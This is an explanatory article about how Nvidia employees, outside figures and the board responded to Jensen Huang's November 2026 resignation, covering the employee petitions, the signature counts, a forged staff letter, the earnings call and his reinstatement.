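# How Nvidia employees reacted to Jensen Huang's resignation and reinstatement in November 2026

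## Why Huang resigned and what employees were told

Nvidia is an American company and the world's leading maker of advanced chips for artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and led it for 33 years as president, chief executive and member of the board. He resigned from all three posts on 12 November 2026, two weeks after the first press reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted him through a businesswoman close to him. The board reinstated him in all three on 23 November. In between, Nvidia employees pressed for his return on an internal forum, in a public petition and in a letter to directors. They also wanted an explanation for his resignation.

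### The allegations

The New York Times published the first report on 29 October. According to the newspaper, US intelligence officials believed that Alice Huang, a Chinese executive who is not related to Jensen Huang, had developed a close relationship with him and was passing information to Beijing. The reporters linked her to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. According to an AFP timeline in The New Indian Express' *AI and spies* (2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources also suspected Megaspeed of steering some of those chips to China, where US export controls restrict what Nvidia may sell.

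Nvidia at first treated the matter as routine. In *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026), ABC News quoted a spokesperson who called Huang's dealings with her "not unusual or unexpected" and said meeting customers was part of a chief executive's job. The spokesperson was also confident that the government would tell the company about anyone it considered a threat to American industry. That confidence looks misplaced, because a later New York Times report, republished by The Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), states that officials never gave Huang a "defensive briefing", the usual warning to a person whom a foreign service may be targeting.

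On 6 November, people briefed on US surveillance told the New York Times that China's top intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, had recruited Alice Huang to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang. Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026) reproduces the passage. The alleged aim was to learn about American AI chips and perhaps to influence Nvidia to push for selling its best ones to China. Senior Republicans in Congress asked Jensen Huang to come and answer questions.

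Two days later, on Sunday 8 November, he apologized to the whole company in an email that Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. He wrote, "I was unfaithful to my wife," but named nobody. Mollman (2026), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, notes that he had not publicly identified Alice Huang as the woman, although the New York Times reported the same day that he had admitted to the board being intimate with an executive whom US intelligence linked to China. In the email he told colleagues that he had fallen short, remained fully committed to Nvidia and would work to earn back their confidence. Employees reading it would have concluded that he was staying.

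In a statement that Sunday, Nvidia's directors announced an independent investigation into the reported intelligence effort, overseen by a committee of independent directors with outside counsel. They wrote that they had no reason to think national security or company secrets had been compromised, and that they had confidence in Huang and his leadership team. On 10 November, the independent directors named Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct the investigation.

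The board's confidence in Huang lasted four days, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. On Wednesday 11 November, the New York Times reported a second relationship, this one with an Nvidia employee who answered directly to Huang. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to fire Huang. Directors met late into the night but announced nothing. By Thursday morning, two days after the lawyers received their brief, Huang had resigned.

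The timing suggests, but does not establish, that Huang left because of a report about a subordinate. The directors had stood by him after the espionage reports and after he admitted an affair, but they parted with him the morning after this report. It raised a different kind of problem for the company, one of workplace power and possibly of what he had told the board. The board gave its own account only later, and the report that it meant to dismiss him came from the press, not from the company.

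Much of the espionage allegation remains unproven. The central claim, that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, rests on unnamed people describing US intelligence that the public has not seen. Those people told the New York Times on 22 November that she had been in touch with an officer of the ministry from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, which overlaps with at least part of the relationship. US officials were still trying to establish the extent of her work with the agency and how long it lasted. She did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, and China's foreign ministry has called the allegations baseless smears. Megaspeed has confirmed that she left the company in August 2025.

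ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) offers some independent support. ABC's own sources described a classified memo from spring 2026 that warned senior officials about the relationship, and a briefing that Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave President Donald Trump in May. This is good evidence that American officials held the suspicion and passed it upwards, but much weaker evidence that the suspicion was correct. According to the New York Times, Trump had played down the concern when advisers raised it. In the week of the resignation, he said the FBI was investigating the ties between the two, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026).

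Mollman found no public evidence that Huang knowingly acted for China or knew of her alleged role. Huang had argued for years that American companies should be free to compete in China, and Mollman cautions that the chronology alone cannot establish that she influenced him. By early December, Huang had denied giving away secrets and had said he did not believe she was a spy, according to the AFP timeline. Both the employees who supported him in November and those who thought he should go therefore took their positions before anyone had settled the facts.

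### The announcement of 12 November

The board announced the resignation in a press release meant for investors and reporters as much as for staff. Nvidia's directors said that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately, and that they would search for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. They still planned to release quarterly results on 17 November, and they expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

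Colette Kress became interim CEO while remaining chief financial officer, a job she had held since September 2013. Before that, she had spent nearly 25 years in finance roles at technology companies including Cisco and Microsoft. Harvey Jones became the first board chair in Nvidia's history. He had once run Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, and had spent more than 30 years as an entrepreneur, executive and investor. Kress would run the company day to day, and Jones would speak for the directors, who had to choose her successor.

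The board gave no reason in the release for Huang's resignation, the subject employees cared about most. It did not mention either relationship, the alleged intelligence operation, the report that directors had been about to fire him, or the investigation it had announced four days before, so a reader could not tell whether that inquiry would continue without him. The directors called his contributions "profound" and "immeasurable". Martin (2026) noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the announcement did not quote Huang, which is unusual for a founder leaving after three decades. Kress described Nvidia's people as the source of its strength, but she did not include employees when she listed those the company would focus on serving: customers, partners, developers and shareholders.

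The board had respectable reasons to say so little. An investigation had just started, the FBI was reportedly involved, and the second story concerned an employee with a claim to privacy. A lawyer would probably have advised the board to write even less. But saying so little predictably left employees to rely on newspaper stories for an explanation. On Sunday they had read a personal apology from Huang, who promised to win back their trust, and on Thursday they read that he was gone.

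### How Huang ran the company

Nvidia's flat management structure helps explain the reaction. Roughly 60 executives reported directly to Huang, while the chief executive of a large company more commonly has about ten direct reports. Meeting each of 60 people for half an hour a week would take 30 hours. Such an arrangement therefore tends to push business into larger meetings, where many senior people hear the same thing from the same person at once. It also leaves no obvious deputy. Stanciuc, who puts the number of direct reports only at "dozens", blames Huang for creating the succession vacuum he left behind. The board did not explain on 12 November how Kress would manage as many people on top of her finance job.

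Ordinary engineers could also reach Huang through "Top 5" emails, short lists of the things that matter most in the sender's work. Shiqin "Darrell" Dai, a robotics research engineer who announced in November that he was leaving, described the practice in a post on X, which the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) summarised in *黄仁勋卸任引发员工离职，英伟达机器人工程师公开发声*. According to Dai, Huang read the emails, used them to follow projects, and joined in the discussion, which made ordinary employees feel that someone at the top was listening. Dai connected this with a wider engineering culture in which Nvidia encouraged people to explore and take risks.

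This is one admirer's description, and it doesn't show how often a sender got a reply. Nvidia employs tens of thousands of people, so most of them cannot have had much correspondence with the chief executive. The channel could still matter even if it was little used. It belonged to Huang personally rather than to his office, and an engineer who valued it had no assurance that a successor would keep it up. For that engineer, the resignation was also a change in working conditions.

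### Pay in shares

Employees also had a financial stake in the company, because Nvidia pays much of their compensation in shares. American technology companies usually grant shares when an employee joins and make further grants later. The employee receives each grant in instalments over several years, as long as they stay. The value of their pay therefore depends on the share price, and anyone who quits gives up the shares they have not yet received.

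Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 8 percent in November after the board opened its investigation, erasing around $300 billion in market value, according to AFP. By the morning of the resignation the loss had reached roughly $600 billion, according to Stanciuc, and the shares fell by as much as another 10 percent on the news that Huang had left. An engineer still waiting for $200,000 worth of stock would have lost up to $20,000 on paper from that last fall alone. The turmoil also threatened Nvidia's business. Martin reported that resellers of Nvidia's systems had heard from a few uneasy customers even before the resignation, and that at least one customer was holding back a purchase.

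An employee who wanted Huang back may have admired him, worried about the share price, or most likely both, and a signature on a petition doesn't show which. Share-based pay also complicates any threat to resign in protest, because it gives staff a strong reason to object when investors are alarmed and an equally strong reason to stay.

### Events from 12 to 23 November 2026

Some reports give the length of the exit as 12 days. The two announcements are 11 days apart, or 12 counting both the first and last days. The entries for 13, 15 and 16 November follow the AFP timeline.

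- **12 November:** The board announces Huang's resignation and appoints Kress interim CEO and Jones chair.
- **13 November:** US lawmakers summon Huang to answer questions in early December.
- **15 November:** An open letter for his reinstatement passes 158,000 signatures, Elon Musk's among them, and Trump says he is open to the idea.
- **16 November:** Washington tightens its export controls on AI chips.
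- **17 November:** Nvidia's board sets up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.
- **22 November:** The New York Times reports that the board has rejected the idea of bringing Huang back.
- **23 November:** Nvidia announces that the board has voted unanimously to reinstate him, with Jones remaining as chair and the investigation continuing.

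## The first appeals for his return, 12 to 15 November

Employees began lobbying the board before Huang left. The technology magazine WIRED reviewed internal Nvidia correspondence and reported on it within a day of the resignation. Its article, which Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) quotes at length, describes a forum post with many comments, an email to the whole company and some supportive messages on LinkedIn. An open letter from outside the company's channels followed on Friday 13 November, and its signature counter soon drew more press attention than anything employees had written internally.

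### The suggestion-box post

A longtime engineer wrote the suggestion-box post while Huang was still chief executive. The engineer asked the directors to share their investigation's findings with employees, formally ask staff how they felt "about Jensen's continuing as our CEO", and consider the answers before acting.

The board had at most three days to do any of this. It announced the investigation on Sunday 8 November, and the engineer presumably wrote after that, since the post mentions findings. EconoTimes' *Campaign Calls for Jensen Huang's Return as Nvidia CEO After Resignation* (2026) cites a filing with the US securities regulator in which Nvidia says the board accepted Huang's resignation on Wednesday 11 November, a day before announcing it. According to WIRED, many employees had expected the investigation to finish before anything big changed, and they now wanted to know why it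 had not.

The engineer's requests concerned procedure, and someone who thought Huang should go could have supported all of them, because a formal survey of staff might have gone against him. But the post had more than 1,600 comments by the time WIRED saw it, and "several" of them asked the directors to find a way to bring Huang back. One anonymous commenter wrote "bring back THE boss". Another argued that everybody makes mistakes and that Huang had done enough good to deserve a second chance.

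Other outlets reported broader support. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments*, changed "several" to "many", and the summary attached to the article describes employees flooding the suggestion box with 1,600 comments urging his return. The summary of Kanchwala's *Nvidia Employees Demand Jensen Huang's Return As CEO Hours After Resignation*, in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, describes the comments as mostly favouring his return. The passage that Slashdot quotes supports neither version. WIRED gave a total and a few examples, but did not count the commenters on each side.

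Even if 1,600 different people had written one comment each and all wanted Huang back, they would have made up just under 4 percent of a workforce of about 42,000. The real number of commenters was probably lower, since people in long threads usually reply to each other. The total is poor evidence of what employees thought, though it is good evidence that the subject interested them greatly.

### The email and the LinkedIn posts

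One employee emailed the entire company to demand transparency about Huang's exit. The employee did not claim that Huang was infallible, but rejected the idea that fairness required keeping a distance from someone whose leadership had meant so much to staff. They also wrote that the world would not deserve Huang if America failed him. It took some nerve to send this to tens of thousands of colleagues while the board was investigating the matter.

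WIRED also spoke to an employee who had worked at Nvidia for about two years and did not have permission to talk to the press. The employee believed that the wish for Huang's reinstatement was widespread and worried that Nvidia would eventually suffer without its founder. Many people were stunned, but work continued as usual, and WIRED did not report anyone stopping work in protest.

In the hours after the announcement, about two dozen employees posted messages of support for Huang on LinkedIn. WIRED looked for posts by employees who backed his resignation and found none. These posts are very weak evidence of what the rest of the workforce thought.

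People post on LinkedIn under their own names, where colleagues, recruiters and future managers can see them. An employee who praised Huang after he resigned risked almost nothing. One who welcomed his exit would have annoyed colleagues, drawn attention to a co-worker whose relationship with Huang was already in the newspapers, and had a lot to explain if Huang returned. The number of employees who spoke up on each side therefore mostly reflects these different incentives.

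A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a third of Nvidia's employees, 14,000 people, thought Huang was right to go. The other 28,000 wrote about 24 posts, or one for every 1,170 people. If the opponents were a tenth as willing to post, they would have written about one post in total, and WIRED would have had roughly a 30 percent chance of finding none. The absence of critical posts is therefore consistent with either thousands of dissenters or hardly any.

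Anonymous surveys let employees give their views without fear of being identified, but they have other weaknesses. Mark (2026), in *88% of Nvidia employees want Jensen Huang to stay*, reported a survey of 232 Nvidia employees on Blind, an app where workers discuss their employers anonymously. Of these, 88 percent wanted Huang to stay, 11 percent wanted him to resign voluntarily and 1 percent wanted the board to remove him. A random sample of that size would give the first figure a margin of error of about four percentage points, but these were users of one app who chose to answer. Mark's outlet, Investment Watch Blog, is also not a strong source. The survey was taken before Huang resigned, and apparently before the news of his relationship with a subordinate, which Mark's headline adds as an update, so some of the 88 percent may have changed their minds that night.

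WIRED later found that some employees had objected on an internal platform before Huang's return. Landymore (2026), in *Nvidia Employees Disgusted by Decision to Rehire Sex Pest CEO Jensen Huang*, quotes one who was unsure "how comfortable I'll be" at a company that did not treat such affairs with the utmost seriousness. Landymore is openly hostile to Huang, but plausibly attributes the lack of open criticism to Nvidia's insistence that it is one team and one family, which leaves little room for questioning its CEO. In December, critical employees also spoke to the journalist Marisa Kabas, who published their accounts as *Affairs shattered Huang’s ‘cult of personality’ within Nvidia, current employees say*. These reports do not establish how common such views were in the first days. The safest conclusion is that Huang had a great deal of support among staff, and that LinkedIn made this support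 look unanimous.

### The open letter

The open letter began circulating on social media on 13 November, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A campaign called Stand with Jensen published it. The campaign describes itself as an independent initiative of current and former employees, partners and shareholders, not endorsed by Nvidia or Huang, according to *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) in the electronics trade publication Evertiq. Employees may well have started the campaign, but nobody outside it could check because the organisers did not give their names.

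The organisers' main demand was that the board reinstate Huang while an independent investigation established the facts, unless the directors could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests. They also wanted the board to do the following:

- say what the investigation covers, how independent it is and when it should end;
- hear Huang's side before settling the matter for good;
- explain its concerns publicly, with the evidence behind them.

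In the suggestion box, the engineer had asked the directors to investigate, report to staff, consult them and only then decide. The open letter's organisers instead wanted Huang back in his job while the investigation ran, and they put the burden of proof on the board. An employee could sensibly support the engineer's proposal and refuse to sign the letter. It would therefore be a mistake to add the 1,600 comments to the signatures as a measure of support for one proposal. Doing so would also count twice anyone who both commented and signed.

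The organisers focused on espionage. They wrote that nobody had shown them evidence that the woman in question worked for a foreign intelligence service, and that "suspicion or association alone" could not justify ending Huang's leadership. They feared that the board had removed him without due process. Their argument is a reasonable reply to the spying reports, but if Huang left because of his relationship with a subordinate, as the timing suggests, the lack of proof about Chinese intelligence is hardly relevant. The organisers could not know why he had left, and one of their demands was to be told.

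Signatures came in quickly. Fathima Zahra H's *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return*, in the Daily Pioneer, recorded an early total. By the afternoon of Saturday 14 November the count had passed 115,000, according to TechCrunch figures in Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026). On Sunday, The New Indian Express' *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026) recorded 133,326 signatures on the campaign website's counter, which was above 150,000 by the evening. The AFP timeline gives 158,000 for the same day.

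On Monday 16 November, the technology site TechRadar reported 175,000 signatures in *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'*, and Lilly (2026) reported 179,000 in *Call It A Comeback?* The figures differ mainly because the writers checked the petition at different times. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* gives both 91,000 and 130,000 in its opening lines.

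Elon Musk was the most famous name on the list. Evertiq reported that he confirmed on X on 13 November that he was signing the letter. But EconoTimes noted that Musk had written only that he intended to sign a petition, without naming this one, and Tom's Hardware could not tell which petition he meant. He clearly supported Huang, though, and a day later he gave a business reason, saying that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that the company would lose some of them without him.

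The list also included Tim Sweeney of Epic Games, Tobias Lütke of Shopify, the former Uber chief Travis Kalanick and Steve Chen, a co-founder of YouTube. MIT Technology Review found a sizeable group from Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, and from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, as well as several influential Nvidia researchers. Many of the outsiders had an interest in open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run, and Huang had become a leading defender of such models in Washington. Investors in this group stood to profit if start-ups could build on cheap models without paying the largest technology companies. Their reasons for wanting Huang back had little to do with how he ran Nvidia or treated its employees.

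### How many employees signed

By the evening of 15 November, more than 7,500 people on the campaign's list had named Nvidia as their current employer, according to Evertiq. Another 1,400 said they had once worked there, and over 80,000 said they owned shares. Self-described current employees accounted for about one signature in twenty. The campaign stated on its site that it did not verify signatories' affiliations.

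The reported number of employees seeking his return then kept rising. According to EconoTimes, Reuters reported more than 8,400 on 16 November and CBS News more than 8,800, though the two reports don't give a common time for their counts. On 20 November, Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) gave the largest figure.

The 10,000 figure is very probably a later count of signatures on the same letter. It follows the earlier counts of 7,500, 8,400 and 8,800, and growth slowed as one would expect when a petition runs out of willing signatories, with about 1,300 more between Sunday evening and Monday, then about 1,200 over the next four days. No other known appeal came near that size. The newspaper also put "employees" in quotation marks, which fits a list on which people state their own employer. But this is an inference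 from the numbers. The Hindustan Times attributes the figure to another report, and nobody has published a dated count from the campaign's website that would confirm the match.

The latest published headcount is roughly 42,000, which Evertiq gives alongside the campaign's own estimate that 18 percent of staff had signed. The true total in November may have been higher, since Nvidia grew from about 29,600 employees at the end of its 2024 financial year to about 36,000 a year later, according to Quartz. With 42,000 employees, 7,500 signatures would represent 17.9 percent of staff and 10,000 would represent 23.8 percent. With 45,000 employees, the shares would be 16.7 and 22.2 percent.

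False and duplicate signatures would lower these shares in direct proportion:

| Date of report | Claimed employees | Share of 42,000 if all are genuine | If 10% are false or duplicate | If 25% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | 7,500 | 17.9% | 16.1% | 13.4% | 8.9% |
| 16 November (Reuters) | 8,400 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 November (CBS News) | 8,800 | 21.0% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 10.5% |
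| 20 November | 10,000 | 23.8% | 21.4% | 17.9% | 11.9% |

An error rate of 50 percent may sound far-fetched, but outsiders so outnumbered employees on the list that a little dishonesty among them would have gone a long way. Let *E* be the number of real employees among the 150,000 signatories of 15 November, and let *p* be the share of the others who falsely claimed to work at Nvidia. Then, leaving duplicates aside:

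*E* + *p*(150,000 − *E*) = 7,500

If one outsider in a hundred made a false claim, *E* is about 6,060, or 14.4 percent of staff. If two in a hundred did, it is about 4,590, or 10.9 percent. At five in a hundred, false claims alone would account for the whole 7,500. There is no evidence that outsiders made false claims, but an open web form about someone with a celebrity following attracts pranksters, and a rate of one or two in a hundred is plausible.

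The campaign could also have undercounted employees. Most Nvidia employees receive shares, so some may have signed as shareholders, and others may have left out their employer. Asking for confirmation from a company email address could have caught most false claims of employment, but employees would have disliked this, perhaps because it would have exposed every signatory to Nvidia.

These figures seem to support, at most, an estimate that between a tenth and a quarter of the workforce signed. That is a large number of people for a week-old letter, but it is still a minority, and far below the share at OpenAI in 2023, where most employees signed. OpenAI's employees also threatened to leave, whereas none of the Stand with Jensen demands committed anyone to resign. By 15 November Dai, the robotics engineer, had announced his departure, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves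 company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*. The Khalil letter, which Borja (2026) described two days later in *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated*, raised the prospect of more departures.

### The "tiny chorus" objection

The sharpest public attack on the campaign appeared in Fortune on the evening of 15 November. *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros* (George, 2026) dismissed Huang's defenders as a small group whose fame had won them outsized attention. Bill George, a former chief executive of the medical device maker Medtronic, wrote it with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian. The four had supported Sam Altman's return to OpenAI and Steve Jobs's return to Apple, but they argued that Huang's case was different.

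An affair between a boss and a direct report can compromise the subordinate and leave colleagues wondering whether promotions were earned. McDonald's and Nestlé dismissed chief executives over relationships with staff, and Intel's chief executive resigned after the company learned of a past relationship with an employee.

But they considered this Nvidia's least serious problem. They mainly accused Nvidia of a "culture of noncompliance" with the rules on selling chips to China, a phrase they took from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They said this mattered whether or not Alice Huang was a spy. They cited shipment records, reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, that linked Megaspeed to Chinese buyers' orders for Nvidia's best chips, worth almost $12 billion from early 2024 to mid-2025. They also cited documents, reviewed by Bloomberg, in which a company founded by Alice Huang told a Chinese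 credit registry that it held servers with banned Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre.

The objection about size is weak if it covers employees. The list had more than 150,000 names when the piece came out. Even if half the claimed employees were false, about 3,750 real ones had signed, nearly 9 percent of the company, which is too many to call a tiny chorus. But George and his co-authors were referring to prominent technology figures, such as Musk and the investor Gavin Baker. They did not discuss Nvidia's staff, so the employee numbers are more a gap in their account than a refutation of it. They could fairly add that, on the campaign's own figures, at least three quarters of Nvidia's workforce had not signed.

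The number of signatures does not answer their second complaint, that Huang's defenders were dismissing a national security problem. The open letter's organisers addressed security only by asking for proof that one woman worked for Chinese intelligence. None of the demands that Evertiq lists concerns export controls. If Nvidia's chips were reaching China on the scale alleged, a board could reasonably replace its chief executive without proving that he had known about it, because overseeing sales was his job.

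The evidence in Fortune concerns where the chips went and who handled them. It does not show that the directors parted with Huang for that reason. The organisers had asked the board to reinstate him unless it could show that his departure served the company, which left room for such a reason. If the board had acted over exports, it could have said so and forced the campaign to argue the point. As of 15 November the directors had given no reason, and Nvidia had not commented on the letter.

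## The warning to the board and its refusal, 16 to 21 November

The open letter had asked the board to reinstate Huang but had not said what employees would do if the board refused. In a letter to the directors that became public on 16 November, an Nvidia manager warned that some of the company's most valuable people might leave. The next day the chair told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

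### The Khalil letter

The manager was Nader Khalil, Nvidia's director of developer technology, which is a management rank and not a board seat. He sent the letter to the company's leadership, its ten board members and Huang's roughly 60 direct reports, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's article, carried by Hindustan Times as *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter* (2026), presents the letter as an escalation of the internal push for Huang's return. It was online in India on the morning of 17 November, Monday evening in California, so the directors knew the warning was public when they faced investors on Tuesday.

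Khalil wrote that "irreplaceable" talent was "now contemplating departing", as quoted by Borja. He also argued that Huang's relationships around the world gave Nvidia a strategic advantage and that Huang was uniquely qualified to lead it. Khalil added that Huang's leadership was critical to keeping the United States dominant in AI, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Директор Nvidia Халил* (2026). Many employees said that they had joined Nvidia and stayed because of Huang and the culture he had built.

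The argument about relationships had some merit. Musk had already made a similar point about Nvidia's handshake deals, and Reuters later reported that some Chinese customers had cancelled or withheld chip orders after Huang resigned. But those customers had another reason to hesitate, because on 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a change that would stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips. The board was also investigating whether one of Huang's relationships had exposed the company to Chinese intelligence. A director could agree that his personal ties were very valuable and still conclude that Nvidia relied on them too much.

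It is not clear how many people Khalil had in mind. Neither 凤凰网 nor Коммерсантъ names anyone who was planning to leave, and both present Khalil as the letter's only signatory. On that evidence, the letter was one manager's report of what he had heard or seen among colleagues.

Without names, the directors could not easily check the claim. Huang's direct reports could, because they ran those teams and would have known who was restless. By sending them the letter, Khalil gave the board about 60 people to ask. This also made things awkward for Kress, since executives who now answered to her had received a letter calling for her predecessor's return.

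### The forged letter and the proposed demonstration

A fake letter with a more dramatic threat had appeared on X three days earlier, on 13 November. In it, senior Nvidia figures appeared to demand that the board resign and Huang return, and to threaten that they would all leave for SpaceX, Musk's space company, if the directors refused. The supposed signatories included the chief scientist, Bill Dally; the chief technology officer, Michael Kagan; Chris Malachowsky, who co-founded Nvidia with Huang; and Ian Buck, a vice-president whom observers considered a possible successor to Huang.

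The South Korean news site iNews24 reported in *엔비디아 임원 서한은 '가짜'* (2026) that the forger had copied the 2023 OpenAI staff letter almost word for word. The forger replaced "OpenAI" with "Nvidia", "Sam Altman" with "Jensen Huang" and "Microsoft" with "Elon Musk". People who remember hearing that Nvidia's top engineers threatened to quit together may be thinking of this forgery. Khalil's letter, by contrast, warned about what other people might do, and neither summary of it includes a threat by him to resign.

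Reports during the campaign mentioned an idea for a demonstration on Nvidia's campus, but it seems not to have taken place. Demonstrating would have been harder for employees than signing the petition, because colleagues and managers would have seen them. The most visible gesture at the headquarters may have been that of a man laying flowers at the company's sign, shown in a news agency photograph that iNews24 printed with its article.

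### How many people left

On 18 November, 凤凰网 found no evidence of a mass exodus. Almost all reporting from these days concerns people said to be thinking of leaving. Dai, the robotics engineer, appears to be the only employee the press named as resigning over Huang's exit, and he later reconsidered.

Other people may have left without telling a reporter. Suppose 3 percent of Nvidia's 42,000 employees leave in an ordinary year. That is 1,260 people, or about 38 every 11 days. If Huang's resignation had doubled the rate, another 38 would have left, and outsiders would probably not have noticed. The lack of reports makes it unlikely that hundreds of people quit, but a smaller number could have.

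Headcount is also a poor test of what Khalil wrote, because he was worried about people Nvidia could not replace, and there can't have been many of them. According to 凤凰网, Tom's Hardware judged that technical progress could suffer if the company lost key staff with long experience of its chip architecture and computing systems. Losing twenty such people, or one employee in 2,100, would not be an exodus, but it could set back a generation of chips.

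Khalil's warning was about what would happen if Huang did not return, and the board reinstated him too soon for a fair test of it. Senior engineers who want to leave usually find another job first, and may wait for their next instalment of shares. They also had reason to wait and see whether the board would give way.

The warning is also open to doubt, because thinking about leaving commits employees to nothing, and those who want a board to change its mind have an incentive to say they are thinking about it. Most would also have given up shares by leaving, although those shares were now worth less. Nvidia's stock had lost 24 percent in November before the results came out, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia posts $115.8 billion revenue in first quarter since Huang resignation* (2026). An engineer who had $200,000 in shares still to receive at the start of the month would now have forfeited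 $152,000, which a competitor could more easily match.

Khalil's claim was therefore plausible but unproven. The directors had good reason to ask Huang's direct reports about it, but not to assume that most employees were about to leave.

### The earnings call of 17 November

The board answered publicly on Tuesday 17 November, on Nvidia's first quarterly earnings call without Huang. Jones, the chair, gave the reason for the resignation that the board had left out of its press release five days before. He told investors that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms".

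The directors had accepted the resignation unanimously, and the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". It had hired a search firm and would consider candidates from inside and outside Nvidia. Jones refused to take questions about the resignation or the investigation. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) observed that none of the eight analysts who spoke on the call pressed him.

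Jones's explanation weakened the open letter's main argument, about unproven espionage, because the board now said that Huang had left over his personal conduct.

The explanation was still vague. "Personal behavior" could mean Huang's relationship with a subordinate, his relationship with Alice Huang, or both. It could also cover what he had told colleagues, since Reuters' sources said he had misled the general counsel and the chief marketing officer about Alice Huang, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Jensen Huang says he’s willing to return to Nvidia*. The word "voluntarily" seems to conflict with the Wall Street Journal's report that the company had been preparing to fire him, but both can be true because executives often resign when they expect to lose the job anyway.

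This answer told employees little. The engineer behind the suggestion-box post and the organisers of the open letter had both asked for much more than the half sentence they got on a call for investors. Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief* reported that Jones would communicate further when appropriate. The board could hardly have published its evidence while the investigation was still running, but it could have told its own staff first.

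The directors had probably settled their position before the Journal published its story, rather than as a considered reply to Khalil. CNBC had already reported on Monday that the board was not considering Huang's return. The directors also had strong reasons to keep their distance from Huang that week. On Monday the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. On Tuesday the Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was looking into whether Nvidia had misled investors. Jones said that the next chief executive would have to navigate national security questions "very carefully".

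His wording left a little room for a change of mind, because "does not intend" described only the board's plans that day. Lichtenberg nevertheless wrote that the board had "ended the talk" of a comeback. Five days later the same directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Kahl (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, compares this reversal with Jones's words.

### Kress on staff and the roadmap

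The only question that touched on the employees' campaign came from Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, who asked Kress about keeping talent and the change of leadership. She replied that "there are diverse opinions" among employees, but that from a business perspective it was "business as usual". She added that employees were "committed to doing their life's work" at Nvidia, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

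"Diverse opinions" was probably the most accurate description anyone at Nvidia had given in public. She acknowledged that many people wanted Huang back without claiming that everyone did. But her reported answer included no figures on resignations, and she could hardly have told investors that important engineers were about to leave.

She was more definite about products. She said Nvidia's roadmap, its published schedule of future chips, was "on track". Vera Rubin Ultra would replace the current platform, Vera Rubin, in 2027, and a new architecture called Feynman would follow in 2028. She said large cloud companies had put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half as long as its predecessor had taken. Supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, and customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us". She added that leaders of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's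 chips, were visiting Nvidia's offices that week.

This directly answered Musk's worry about handshake deals, but it was a weaker answer to Khalil's warning about talent. Chips take years to design, so engineers would have done much of the work for 2027 while Huang was in charge. If important designers had left in November 2026, the damage would have shown up in later products. Kerravala similarly argues that Nvidia had shown it could execute without its founder, but not who would decide its direction.

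Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. This figure also needs caution, because the quarter ended on 25 October, four days before the first press report about Alice Huang. The forecast is better evidence, because management made it after Jensen Huang had left. Investors had wondered whether Kress would abandon the earlier prediction of 70 percent growth for the financial year ending in January 2028. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she raised it to 75 percent.

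The shares rose 3 to 5 percent in late trading. Even a 5 percent gain left them about a fifth below their level at the start of the month, so employees paid in stock had recovered only a small part of their losses. The evening still went well for the directors, because the share price had risen after they refused to take Huang back.

### Huang's offer to return

A few hours before the call, Huang made his first public statement since resigning. He posted on X that he owned his mistakes "completely" and would cooperate with the board's investigation. He apologised and thanked friends and colleagues for their support. He wrote that he had seen "an outpouring of calls" for his return from employees, investors, business partners and customers. He "would be honored to answer these calls" if the board decided that his return was in the interest of shareholders, employees, the company and America.

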